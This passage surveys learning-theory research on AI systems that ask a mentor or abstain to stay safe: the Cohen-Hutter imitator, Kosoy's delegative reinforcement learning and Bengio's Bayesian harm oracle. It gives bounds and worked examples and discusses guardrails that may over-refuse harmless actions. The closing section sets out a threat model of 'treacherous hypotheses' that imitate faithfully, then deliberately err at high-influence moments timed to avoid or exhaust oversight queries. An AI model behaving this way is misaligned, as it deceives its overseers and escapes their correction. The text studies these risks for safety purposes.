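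The trade is much easier to accept if the permitted mistakes are needless precautions. Suppose a chemical plant has 40 on-off readings, and its state is dangerous whenever at least one reading from an unknown list is on. A learner that may never be wrong could need about a million questions here, as with the valve. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the readings into dangerous, harmless and undecided ones:

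- If a reading known to be dangerous is on, the learner answers "dangerous".
- If only harmless readings are on, it answers "safe".
- If exactly one undecided reading is on, and no dangerous one, it asks, and the answer settles that reading.
- If two or more undecided readings are on, it answers "dangerous". If this is wrong, all of them are harmless.

Each mistake settles at least two readings and each question settles at least one, so a learner that makes M mistakes asks at most 40 − 2M questions. The learner never labels a dangerous state safe, so its mistakes, at most 20, are all false alarms. Someone still has to check the alarms to find out which were false.

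Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, develop a general theory of this asymmetry. Their learner checks a language model's reasoning step by step, and an expert then reveals where the first error was. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. They consider soundness mistakes worse because later steps can build on an error, whereas the model can try again after a needless rejection. They therefore limit only the number of soundness mistakes and minimize the total number of mistakes.

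Balcan and colleagues' dimension for this problem resembles the extended Littlestone dimension, with needless rejections in place of abstentions. In the worst case, a learner that may never accept a wrong step rejects |H| − 1 correct ones. Balcan and colleagues show that allowing one more soundness mistake, meaning one more wrong step accepted, can prevent arbitrarily many needless rejections. They also weight the two kinds of mistake separately and characterize the lowest weighted total that a deterministic learner can guarantee. A designer could use this result to decide whether to allow more soundness mistakes in exchange for fewer needless rejections.

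Some large classes do not require this trade-off. One example is a river-crossing puzzle in which the learner doesn't know at first which moves are allowed. It accepts only moves it knows to be allowed, and after each needless rejection it learns that one more move is allowed. With 30 possible moves there are about 1.1 billion possible sets of rules, but the learner makes at most 30 needless rejections and never accepts a forbidden move. This works because the rules for different moves are independent, so each answer about a new move halves the number of rule sets that remain possible.

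### Adversarial inputs in a random stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* introduced a setting in which the adversary controls only some of the inputs. The rest come at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner can't tell which are which. All mistakes count, but abstentions count only on the random inputs. The limits then depend on the VC dimension d, so the learner can learn even a danger level that can be any real number.

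*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the distribution. Over T inputs, the algorithm makes at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, on average, at most two counted abstentions. For d = 1 and a million inputs, the limit is 48 mistakes.

A learner that does not know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that mistakes and counted abstentions together can reach the order of √T even when d is 1. Their adversary divides the run into about √T blocks, only one of which is random. The learner can't tell which block it is, so an abstention counts with probability about 1/√T. The adversary also arranges the labels so that a prediction is wrong with about the same probability. Each round therefore adds about 1/√T to the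 expected total whether the learner predicts or abstains, and T rounds add about √T.

Edelman and Goel also propose a measure called the certificate dimension, which reflects how few earlier answers can certify a prediction. It is 3 for rules that divide a plane with a straight line, which gives a combined error of about T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) describes a more general trade-off in which, for any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces the learner to make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) counted abstentions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* adds the dependence on d. If the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the paper's algorithm makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) counted abstentions, and no learner does better for the hardest classes. At α = 0, a learner whose expected number of mistakes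 stays below a certain constant may therefore have to abstain on a fixed share of the ordinary inputs, however long it runs.

These results don't bound the number of queries, because abstentions on the adversary's inputs are free and unlimited. If every abstention went to a mentor, the adversary could force the learner to keep asking questions forever. However, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* proves essentially the same limits for a learner that never sees the answer after abstaining, so a system that can safely do nothing could abstain without asking anyone.

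## A Bayesian imitator with a prior over all programs

A learner that must never be wrong has to ask the mentor whenever any surviving hypothesis, however far-fetched, disagrees with the rest. A Bayesian learner can ignore hypotheses with very little weight, accepting a small risk that one of them is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents such a learner and proves a limit on how often it asks.

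Cohen and colleagues study an imitator, a learner that tries to act as its mentor would. Its hypotheses are policies, each of which gives a probability for every possible action after any history. The mentor may act partly at random, so one observed action rarely rules out a policy. Earlier theory on imitation covered only environments that restart, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so their imitator might not get another car after a crash.

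The class can be any list of policies, even an infinite one. One of the paper's examples contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, weighted by the simplicity prior. The designer needs to assume only that the mentor's policy is on the list, which is the realizability assumption again.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

In each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It calculates the posterior weight of every policy. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probabilities that the policy gave to the mentor's past actions, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Steps in which the imitator acted alone don't count, because they contain no information about the mentor.
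2. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with this probability.
4. If the policies in the top set disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the leftover probability to query the mentor, who then picks the action.

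Suppose three policies for discharging patients have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The top set includes the second policy, which has a third of the combined weight of the first two, but not the third, which has only a tenth of the total. For the current patient, the first policy discharges with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. The imitator therefore discharges the patient with probability 0.7, continues the hospital stay with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2.

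With α at 0.05, the third policy would be in the top set too. If that policy never discharged such a patient, the imitator would not do so on its own either, and it would ask with probability 0.9. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value makes the imitator more cautious. The top set has at most 1/α members.

### What the two main theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Theorem 2 of the paper states that this policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

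The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight. By Bayes' rule, this reciprocal never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows c-fold is at most 1/c. If a share price behaved this way but had a higher chance of growing c-fold, an investor could buy the share, sell it after that growth and make a profit on average, which is impossible. The reciprocal starts at 1/w. The true policy can leave the top set only if the reciprocal reaches 1/α, which is w/α times its starting value, so the chance of this is at most α/w.

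While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to an action is never higher than the mentor's probability of taking it. The imitator therefore never takes an action by itself that the mentor would never take.

Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θₜ is the probability of a query in step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

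where E stands for the expected value. The sum runs over an infinite number of steps, so the query probability must fall towards zero.

However, the theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, and cubing makes small probabilities much smaller. If the imitator asks with probability 1/√t in step t, the cubes add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, but the expected number of queries grows without limit, reaching about 2,000 after a million steps and 2 million after a trillion.

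Cohen and colleagues also convert the theorem into a limit on the number of queries. Let S be the right-hand side of the inequality. For a given sum of cubes, the expected number of queries is largest when the probability is the same in every step, so over T steps it is at most

T^(2/3) · S^(1/3).

The share of steps with a query therefore falls at least as fast as T^(−1/3), so the number of queries is sublinear, as required. But the upper bound on queries is larger than T, and thus vacuous, until the run is longer than S steps. To guarantee that the imitator asks in at most 1% of steps, the run has to last a million times S steps.

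### Why the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w

The formula for S contains 1/w only once, but α depends on w as well. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing unless α is smaller than w. If the true policy may drop out of the top set with probability at most δ, the designer has to set α to δw. Then α⁻³ is 1/(δ³w³), and S is approximately

24 · |A| / (δ³w⁴).

For a policy with an n-bit description, w is about 2⁻ⁿ and S grows as 2⁴ⁿ. The table gives S for two possible actions and δ = 1%, and the number of questions that noiseless enumeration needs for 2ⁿ hypotheses.

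| Bits in the true policy | Questions with enumeration, at most | Steps before the imitator's bound stops being vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 6 × 10³¹ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹²⁸ |

Over a fixed number of steps, the upper bound on the expected number of queries depends on S only through its cube root, so it grows as (1/w)^(4/3). It still grows faster than the number of questions under enumeration, which is proportional to the number of hypotheses.

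The powers come from different steps of the proof. Cohen and colleagues first consider a predictor that sees every action of the mentor and predicts with a weighted average of the n highest-ranked policies. Its squared errors add up to at most 6/w + 3. Averaging over all policies would reduce the total to the order of ln(1/w). For a 20-bit policy, ln(1/w) is about 14, while 1/w is about a million.

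This part of the proof builds on *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005). Minimum description length (MDL) predicts with the single highest-weighted hypothesis instead of an average. According to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, errors of order 1/w are unavoidable for this method in general.

The imitator has to consider each policy in the top set separately. A policy may carry as little as a fraction α of the weight in the average, so its error can be about 1/α times the average's error. Squaring the errors turns this into a factor of α⁻², and summing over as many as 1/α policies contributes another factor of 1/α.

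Finally, the imitator sees the mentor's action only when it asks. A squared disagreement of θ² therefore produces evidence only with probability θ, so the theorem bounds θ³. For a predictor that saw every action, the bound would be on θ².

Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. An improvement may be possible, because the number of questions asked by Lattimore and colleagues' Bayesian learner grows only slightly faster than 1/w. However, that learner sees every outcome, including those it didn't ask about.

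The loose constant also weakens the paper's main safety result, which bounds the probability of a bad event when the imitator replaces the mentor. Querying slightly distorts the probabilities of actions, and the distortions can compound over a run. Solving the inequality shows that the bound is informative only for events that the mentor would cause with probability below e^(−X), where X is the limit on expected queries. For events that the mentor would never cause, the size of X doesn't matter.

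### Restaurants for three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem in which a mentor at an expensive travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The 12 unknown probabilities can each take three values, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies.

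The 17 actions are the 16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing when no client needs a restaurant. A client quits if they can tell from the record that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities.

The simulation used α = 10⁻¹⁴ and ran for 32,768 steps with 20 random seeds. The imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, or about 1.5% of steps, and no client quit.

In one run, after 1,000 steps, the policies in the top set gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one combination of features for the second client. The true probability was 0.22. The imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11, as its probability of picking that combination, and assigned the remaining probability to querying the mentor.

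With equal prior weights, w is 1/531,441, and Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubes to

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The corresponding bound on the expected number of queries in 32,768 steps is about 6 × 10¹⁹, so it is vacuous. At one step per second, it would remain vacuous for about 7 × 10⁴² years.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of α, which keeps the probability of losing the true policy below one in 100 million. With a more ordinary limit of 1%, α would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and S about 3 × 10³¹. Another part comes from the proof, which allows for up to 10¹⁴ policies in the top set even though the class has only 531,441.

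Most of the gap comes from the structure of this class. The posterior splits into 12 separate questions with three possible answers each, and every recommendation gives evidence about four of them. A wrong policy leaves the top set when its weight falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the total, which takes about 47 bits of evidence. The hardest task is telling a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. Each recommendation doubles or halves the odds between the two, and on average shifts them toward the right one by a third of a bit. The imitator therefore needs about 140 recommendations per client, or 420 for all three, which is close to the number Cohen and colleagues measured.

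By this estimate, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas the theorem allows it to grow with the cube of 1/α. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, found a similar contrast for biased coins, the building blocks of this example. For some classes of coins, the errors of MDL prediction can be as large as the general bound allows, but for certain important classes Poland and Hutter proved a bound comparable to that of a full Bayesian average.

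### Initial training and where it fails

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the imitator begin with N consecutive queries. The designer can then treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the policies confidently predict one action and half another, a single query nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. Each doubling reduces S by a factor of about 16 if the designer adjusts α. Twenty such queries could raise the weight of the true policy among a million to nearly 1.

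The remedy fails if the wrong policies almost always agree with the true one. In the extreme case that Cohen and colleagues describe, one policy disagrees with the mentor only in step 1, another only in step 2, and so on, so each query eliminates only one policy. With about a million equally weighted policies, 20 queries raise the true policy's weight from 1/1,048,576 to 1/1,048,556.

Even perfect initial training doesn't make the bound useful right away. Suppose it raises the weight of the true policy in the restaurant example to 1/2. With δ = 1%, α can then be 0.005, and S is still about 8 billion steps. Yet an imitator with so little left to learn would probably ask very few questions.

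A class of all programs always contains policies that match the true policy with a single exception. Such policies defeat initial training and are also hard for a KWIK learner. The imitator can ignore an exception if specifying it takes enough extra bits to push the policy's weight, relative to that of the true policy, below α. But α has to be as small as δw. For a true policy of n bits and δ = 1%, the imitator must still consider exceptions that take up to about n + 7 extra bits, and there can be around 2^(n+7) of them.

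The situations that trigger these exceptions can also keep turning up for a very long time. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider programs that imitate a trusted person until some event happens for the first time and then do something else. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows over time more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

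The same paper shows why averaging over all policies to avoid the queries can be dangerous. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives a small probability to many actions that the trusted person would never take, because it can't rule them out. A second system that maximizes reward while staying close to this imitator can exploit these small probabilities. In an experiment, a system played a teacher who earned reward for a student's cheerful replies, and a fixed budget limited how far its behavior over a whole conversation could depart from that of the language model Mixtral. With the larger of two budgets, the system learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward.

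The proposed solution is to stay close to the cautious imitator instead, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns it and asks for help with the remaining probability. The paper calls the bound on the sum of cubes encouraging but lists the continuing need for human help as a possible drawback. It reports no experiment with the cautious imitator because nobody knows how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation.

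### A pessimistic agent with no rate

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, earlier studied an agent that pursues reward and may come to outperform its mentor. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

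To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any event that is simple enough to compute, even if the designer can't describe the event. For each such event, the class contains a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If this model is among those the agent considers, the agent either avoids the event or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's prior weight. To keep that bound at 1% for a 100-bit model, β has to be within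 about 10⁻³² of 1.

The probability of a query tends to zero here too, but with no guaranteed rate. An agent that queried the mentor with probability 1/log₂ t in step t would satisfy this result, yet after a trillion steps it would still query with probability 2.5% and would have made about 26 billion queries. A designer therefore can't assume any particular limit on the number of queries within a system's lifetime.

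Cohen and Hutter explain that no agent can have a general limit on lost reward in environments with traps, where a single wrong step can make recovery impossible. Imitation is easier because the learner only has to find out what the mentor does, not how its environment works. They propose that the mentor lead the initial training here too, to raise the weight of the true world-model.

### An oracle that limits harm but not refusals

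*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the imitator's top set to a guardrail, a separate system that checks another agent's actions. The hypotheses here are theories about the world, and each gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail rejects the action if any theory in the top set gives a probability above a threshold C.

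If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This follows almost directly from the theorem that the truth stays in the top set. The bound on the number of queries has no counterpart here, so the guardrail could keep rejecting harmless actions forever.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which had 1,024 possible combinations. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The guardrail seldom rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward.

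The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. With equal prior weights, α has to be below 1/1,024 for the theorem to give any guarantee, and below about 0.00005 to keep the failure probability to at most 5%. In the middle of the range, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that uses the average estimate of all theories.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. They point out that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor might solve this by demonstrating harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. A rejected action would then lead to new evidence, but nobody has yet proved how many demonstrations this would take.

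Later proposals from the same line of research also leave open the number of refusals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals, and proposes using it as a guardrail that rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this design into a system that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of abstaining. A safe fallback policy can then take over.

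Their safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. It doesn't limit how often the system withholds an answer. The guardrail uses a single approximation of the Bayesian average instead of the most pessimistic theory in a top set, so one far-fetched theory is not enough to block an action. But the guardrail loses the oracle's guarantee that its estimate is almost never below the true probability of harm.

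## Delegating actions when one of N environments is real

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has no guaranteed rate at which its questions decline, because in an environment with traps a single wrong step can have permanent consequences. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives explicit limits on both the questions asked and the reward lost, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the agent's environment is one of N known candidates and that its mentor never enters a trap.

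Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and a query a delegation. When the agent delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent sees the action and what happens next.

### Traps and horizons

The environment has a finite number of states, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, possibly with some randomness. The agent acts in a single continuous run and is never reset to the start.

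A trap is a state from which the agent can't recover the long-term reward it could have had. In Kosoy's example, action a earns a reward of 1 in every step, but taking action b even once puts the agent in a state where it never earns reward again. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm fails in at least one of the two.

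Most earlier guarantees assume that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts over. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sufficiently general classes under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable on a spaceship or in surgery.

Kosoy multiplies the reward in step t by a weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The weights of all the steps add up to 1/α, where α = 1 − γ, and this sum is the effective horizon. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in Cohen and colleagues' imitator.) With γ = 0.99, α is 0.01 and the horizon is 100 steps. The steps after that together carry about 37% of the total weight.

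Regret is the best possible policy's discounted reward minus the agent's, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the best policy earns a discounted average of 0.9 per step, an agent with a regret of 0.1 earns 0.8.

### When the agent delegates

Each of the N hypotheses describes both an environment and how the mentor would behave in it. Under every hypothesis and in every state, the mentor must never take an action that sacrifices long-term reward, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. A mediocre mentor can meet these conditions. For example, if no action leads to a trap, a mentor that acts at random qualifies, but an agent that always delegated to it would have high regret.

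The agent starts with equal weight on all N hypotheses and then does the following:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and adopts an optimal policy for it. This is called posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether some remaining hypothesis says that the mentor would never take this action in this state. If so, it delegates. Otherwise it acts alone, since an action that the mentor might take can't lead into a trap.
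3. After each step, it updates the weights using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. When no such action exists, it delegates to the mentor.

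In the example with actions a and b, suppose the agent picks the first environment and wants to take a. The mentor would never take a under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes a, which refutes the second hypothesis, so the agent never has to ask again.

Without step 4, this rule would be as demanding as KWIK learning, because a single far-fetched hypothesis could force the agent to ask the mentor. The threshold lets the agent take a calculated risk instead of asking.

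### A limit on questions that grows at least as N ln N

Kosoy limits the number of delegations by counting information. The agent's initial uncertainty about which of N equally likely environments is real, measured as entropy, is ln N. When the agent delegates because of a disagreement about its intended action, hypotheses with a combined weight of at least η say that the mentor takes this action with probability above ε. Others, also with a weight of at least η, say that it never does. Seeing what the mentor does therefore removes an expected amount of uncertainty of order ηε or more. The total can't exceed ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

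ln N / (ηε).

This is an average over the N environments, and it covers the agent's infinite lifetime. It applies to an idealized agent that never discards the true hypothesis. The real agent discards it with probability at most η(N − 1), and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

All hypotheses start with a weight of 1/N, so the threshold η must be below 1/N, or the agent could discard them all at once. The bound is therefore at least of order N ln N, even with a mentor that nearly always acts optimally. Keeping the chance of discarding the true hypothesis small requires an even lower η. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are fewer than ten actions, and that chance has to stay below 1%. With the explicit constant from Kosoy's proof, the bound is about 61,000 questions for 10 environments and 18 million for 1,000. At 0.8 seconds per question, the mentor would need 13 hours to answer them for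 10 environments and 168 days for 1,000.

### How long the agent must live

The agent also has to earn nearly as much as the best policy. Kosoy's bound on the regret in any one of the N environments is of order

(α · N⁶ · ln N · τ/ε)^(1/4).

Here α is one minus the discount factor, N is the number of hypotheses, and ε is the least probability with which the mentor takes an optimal action. Roughly, a recoverable mistake loses at most τ steps' worth of reward. τ is related to the mixing time, which is how long the starting state continues to affect the environment when the agent follows the optimal policy. The published formula also has a term for the number of actions, which matters only if 1/ε is smaller than that number. The formula's dependence on N is the same as in the more detailed analysis that Kosoy had earlier posted on a forum.

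For a regret of 0.1, the expression in brackets has to be 0.1⁴, or 1/10,000. The horizon is then

1/α = 10,000 · N⁶ · ln N · τ/ε.

The table sets τ/ε to 1, the most favorable value, and leaves out the constant in front of the bound, which Kosoy does not calculate. The horizon grows with the fourth power of this constant, so a constant of 2 would make every horizon 16 times longer. The last column gives the paper's bound on delegations at the same horizon. This bound is of order 10 · N³ · ln N.

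| Environments | Horizon in steps | Duration at one step per second | Questions, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 730 years | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2²⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10³³ years | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁷⁸ years | 10⁹³ |

The agent asks the mentor in only a tiny share of these steps, about one in a million with 10 environments. For a fixed N, the number of questions grows only with the fourth root of the horizon. But the mentor would need about 1,750 years to answer the questions for 1,000 environments.

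If N is 2ⁿ, each additional bit of description multiplies the horizon by a little more than 64 and the number of questions by a little more than 8. A thousand environments correspond to only about ten bits. For any system with a realistic lifetime, the bound therefore becomes vacuous long before the hypotheses are detailed enough to describe a hospital ward.

### Where the six powers of N come from

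Four of the six powers of N come from turning a bound on average regret into a bound on worst-case regret. Kosoy first proves a bound on regret averaged over the N environments. Regret can't be negative, so the regret in any single environment is at most N times the average. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1 in every environment, the proof therefore needs an average of at most 0.1/N. The average falls only with the fourth root of the horizon, so this takes a horizon N⁴ times longer than an average of 0.1 would.

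A designer who accepts a guarantee on regret averaged over the environments needs a horizon of 10,000 · N² · ln N · τ/ε. With τ/ε = 1 and one step per second, that is 27 days for 10 environments and about 2,200 years for 1,000. But an average regret of 0.1 over 1,000 environments can still mean total failure in 100 of them.

The other two powers of N come from the threshold η. To keep the chance of discarding the truth around 0.1, η has to be about 0.1/N, and the average regret bound contains 1/η². One factor of 1/η comes from the number of delegations. The other comes from a comparison with an agent that happens to have picked the true hypothesis, whose probability may be as low as η.

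Kosoy proves no lower bound, so these steps may be wasteful, but some growth with N is unavoidable. A comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced Cohen and colleagues' imitator, gives an example much like the singletons, in which a learner with N hypotheses has to ask about all N of its decisions.

The same problem can arise with delegation. Suppose a robot has to pass through N − 1 doors in sequence. One hypothesis says that all the doors are safe. Each of the others says that one particular door opens onto a lift shaft and that the mentor would wait in front of it forever. If all the doors are safe, the robot has to delegate at every one, and each door the mentor opens eliminates one hypothesis. If the mentor is hesitant, opening a safe door with a probability of only 1/10 per step and otherwise waiting, each door takes about ten questions.

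In this example the robot needs about N/ε questions, where ε is the probability that the mentor opens a safe door. It could skip a few questions by accepting a small risk, as a learner can with the contaminated batches. The delegation bound of N ln N/ε, with η just below 1/N, is larger only by a logarithmic factor and a constant factor. So most of the growth in that bound comes from the difficulty of the problem, but nobody has shown that the horizon must grow with the sixth power of N.

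### Attempts to improve the bound

Kosoy's forum post *Improved regret bound for DRL* reports a better dependence on N in exchange for a worse one on τ. Its bound on the average regret is proportional to

α^(1/4) · N^(1/2) · (ln N)^(1/3) · τ^(1/3),

with the same dependence on ε as before. But the average bound in the published paper also grows with N^(1/2), and its powers of ln N and τ are only 1/4. The improvement therefore disappears when both bounds are stated as averages.

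Another of Kosoy's posts, *dimensional regret without resets*, replaces the number of hypotheses with measures of how they can differ. One of these is a version of the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, at each input, hypotheses that agree on all the earlier inputs can still disagree. It never exceeds the number of inputs, so it can be finite for an infinite class. The regret also falls faster, roughly with the square root of the horizon. However, the theorem excludes traps and involves no mentor. Kosoy's stated goal for this work is a similar bound for delegation, but the post does not prove one.

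Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow traps and don't use a list of N environments. They object that in a finite environment like Kosoy's, the agent can eventually ask about every state, whereas in the real world the exact same state never appears twice. They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but that number doesn't appear in the published bound. Their agent transfers what it has learned between similar states. As the number of steps grows, its regret per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks a question both approach zero. However, it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy even if the mentor takes the optimal action only occasionally.

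Kosoy's condition on the mentor is also demanding because the mentor's probability of entering a trap has to be exactly zero. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a forum post that preceded the paper, Kosoy calls even a relaxed version of this condition unrealistic for humans. The condition assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, which rules out using the agent to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that a further variant covers some catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone.

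The relaxed version requires the mentor to be reliable only as long as nobody has tampered with its advice or the reward signal. The post also extends this version to a countably infinite list of environments. The agent's regret in each environment still tends to zero as the horizon grows, but the post gives no rate for infinite lists, so a designer can't calculate how long the horizon must be for the regret to become small.

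## The objection that the truth starts with almost no prior weight

The limits on how many questions Kosoy's agent and the imitator ask both rise as the true hypothesis starts with less prior weight. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that this weight would be so small in practice that no mentor could answer all the questions. Cohen and Kosoy both replied.

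### One dissenter per decision

In Christiano's example, a learner has N equally weighted hypotheses about what a human mentor would do and faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. Each hypothesis disagrees with all the others on exactly one decision, and that decision is different for each hypothesis.

Suppose N is 1,000. In each decision, one hypothesis predicts that an action would be catastrophic, while the action is best according to all the others. The exception is a different hypothesis each time. In 999 of the decisions, its prediction is a false alarm. In the remaining one, the exception is the true hypothesis and the action would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask the mentor. Cohen pointed out that the decisions differ slightly, because each false alarm eliminates a hypothesis, but agreed with the conclusion. The learner can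 stop asking only after the decision in which the true hypothesis is the exception, when the mentor's answer eliminates all the others at once. If this is equally likely to happen at any decision, the learner asks about 500 questions on average and 999 in the worst case.

As in the problem of the contaminated batches, the true hypothesis has a prior weight p of 1/N, so the number of questions grows as 1/p. Christiano notes that researchers usually aim for a limit that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but that this seems impossible here without using some other feature of the hypothesis class. He guesses that p is below 2^-(10¹⁴). A description of 10¹⁴ bits would fill 12.5 terabytes, and 1/p would have about 30 trillion digits.

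Initial training could raise the weight of the truth, but Christiano expected it to leave in place treacherous hypotheses, which predict well until a chosen moment and then recommend something harmful.

### Most wrong hypotheses fail early

Cohen accepted that the number of questions can grow at least as fast as 1/p, and added that the proved bound is worse, growing with the fourth power of 1/p. But Cohen called the example preposterous as a description of the real world. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, many of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth (at least half, Cohen guessed) will have predicted different text.

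While that continues, about n observations are enough to eliminate 2ⁿ rivals. For n = 10¹⁴, a mentor who took 0.8 seconds per answer would still need 2.5 million years, so most of the observations would have to come from existing texts and recordings.

Cohen was not sure that this phase ever ends. If it does, the surviving rivals are treacherous hypotheses, which could predict correctly forever but err on purpose. Until they err, they give the observations the same probabilities as the true hypothesis, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights and the truth's weight by the same factor. The ratio of treacherous weight to true weight therefore stays equal to its prior value. If the treacherous hypotheses together start with ten times the weight of the truth, the posterior weight of the truth may rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 1/11, but no higher until some of them err.

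Cohen suggested that the number of questions might then grow in proportion to this ratio, plus a term logarithmic in the prior weight, and thought a mentor could cope with this. Christiano replied that safety would then depend on the early phase, which the theorem doesn't cover, and wanted somebody to formalize it. Cohen agreed, but feared that a formal version might just restate the informal argument in symbols as an assumption.

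The number of questions also depends on when the treacherous hypotheses err. If a thousand of them err at the same step, one answer eliminates them all. Cohen expected many to choose similar times, because some moments offer much more influence over the world than others. They could exhaust the mentor by erring at different times, but each would have to sacrifice its own chance for the benefit of the rest.

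Christiano thought that competent treacherous hypotheses would avoid moments when the learner was sure to ask. Suppose the mentor can answer a billion questions and there are two billion such hypotheses. Then the learner must ask with probability at most 1/2 at one or more of the two billion best opportunities for harm. A treacherous hypothesis could wait for such an opportunity, so the expected harm is at least half the harm possible at the least harmful of the two billion.

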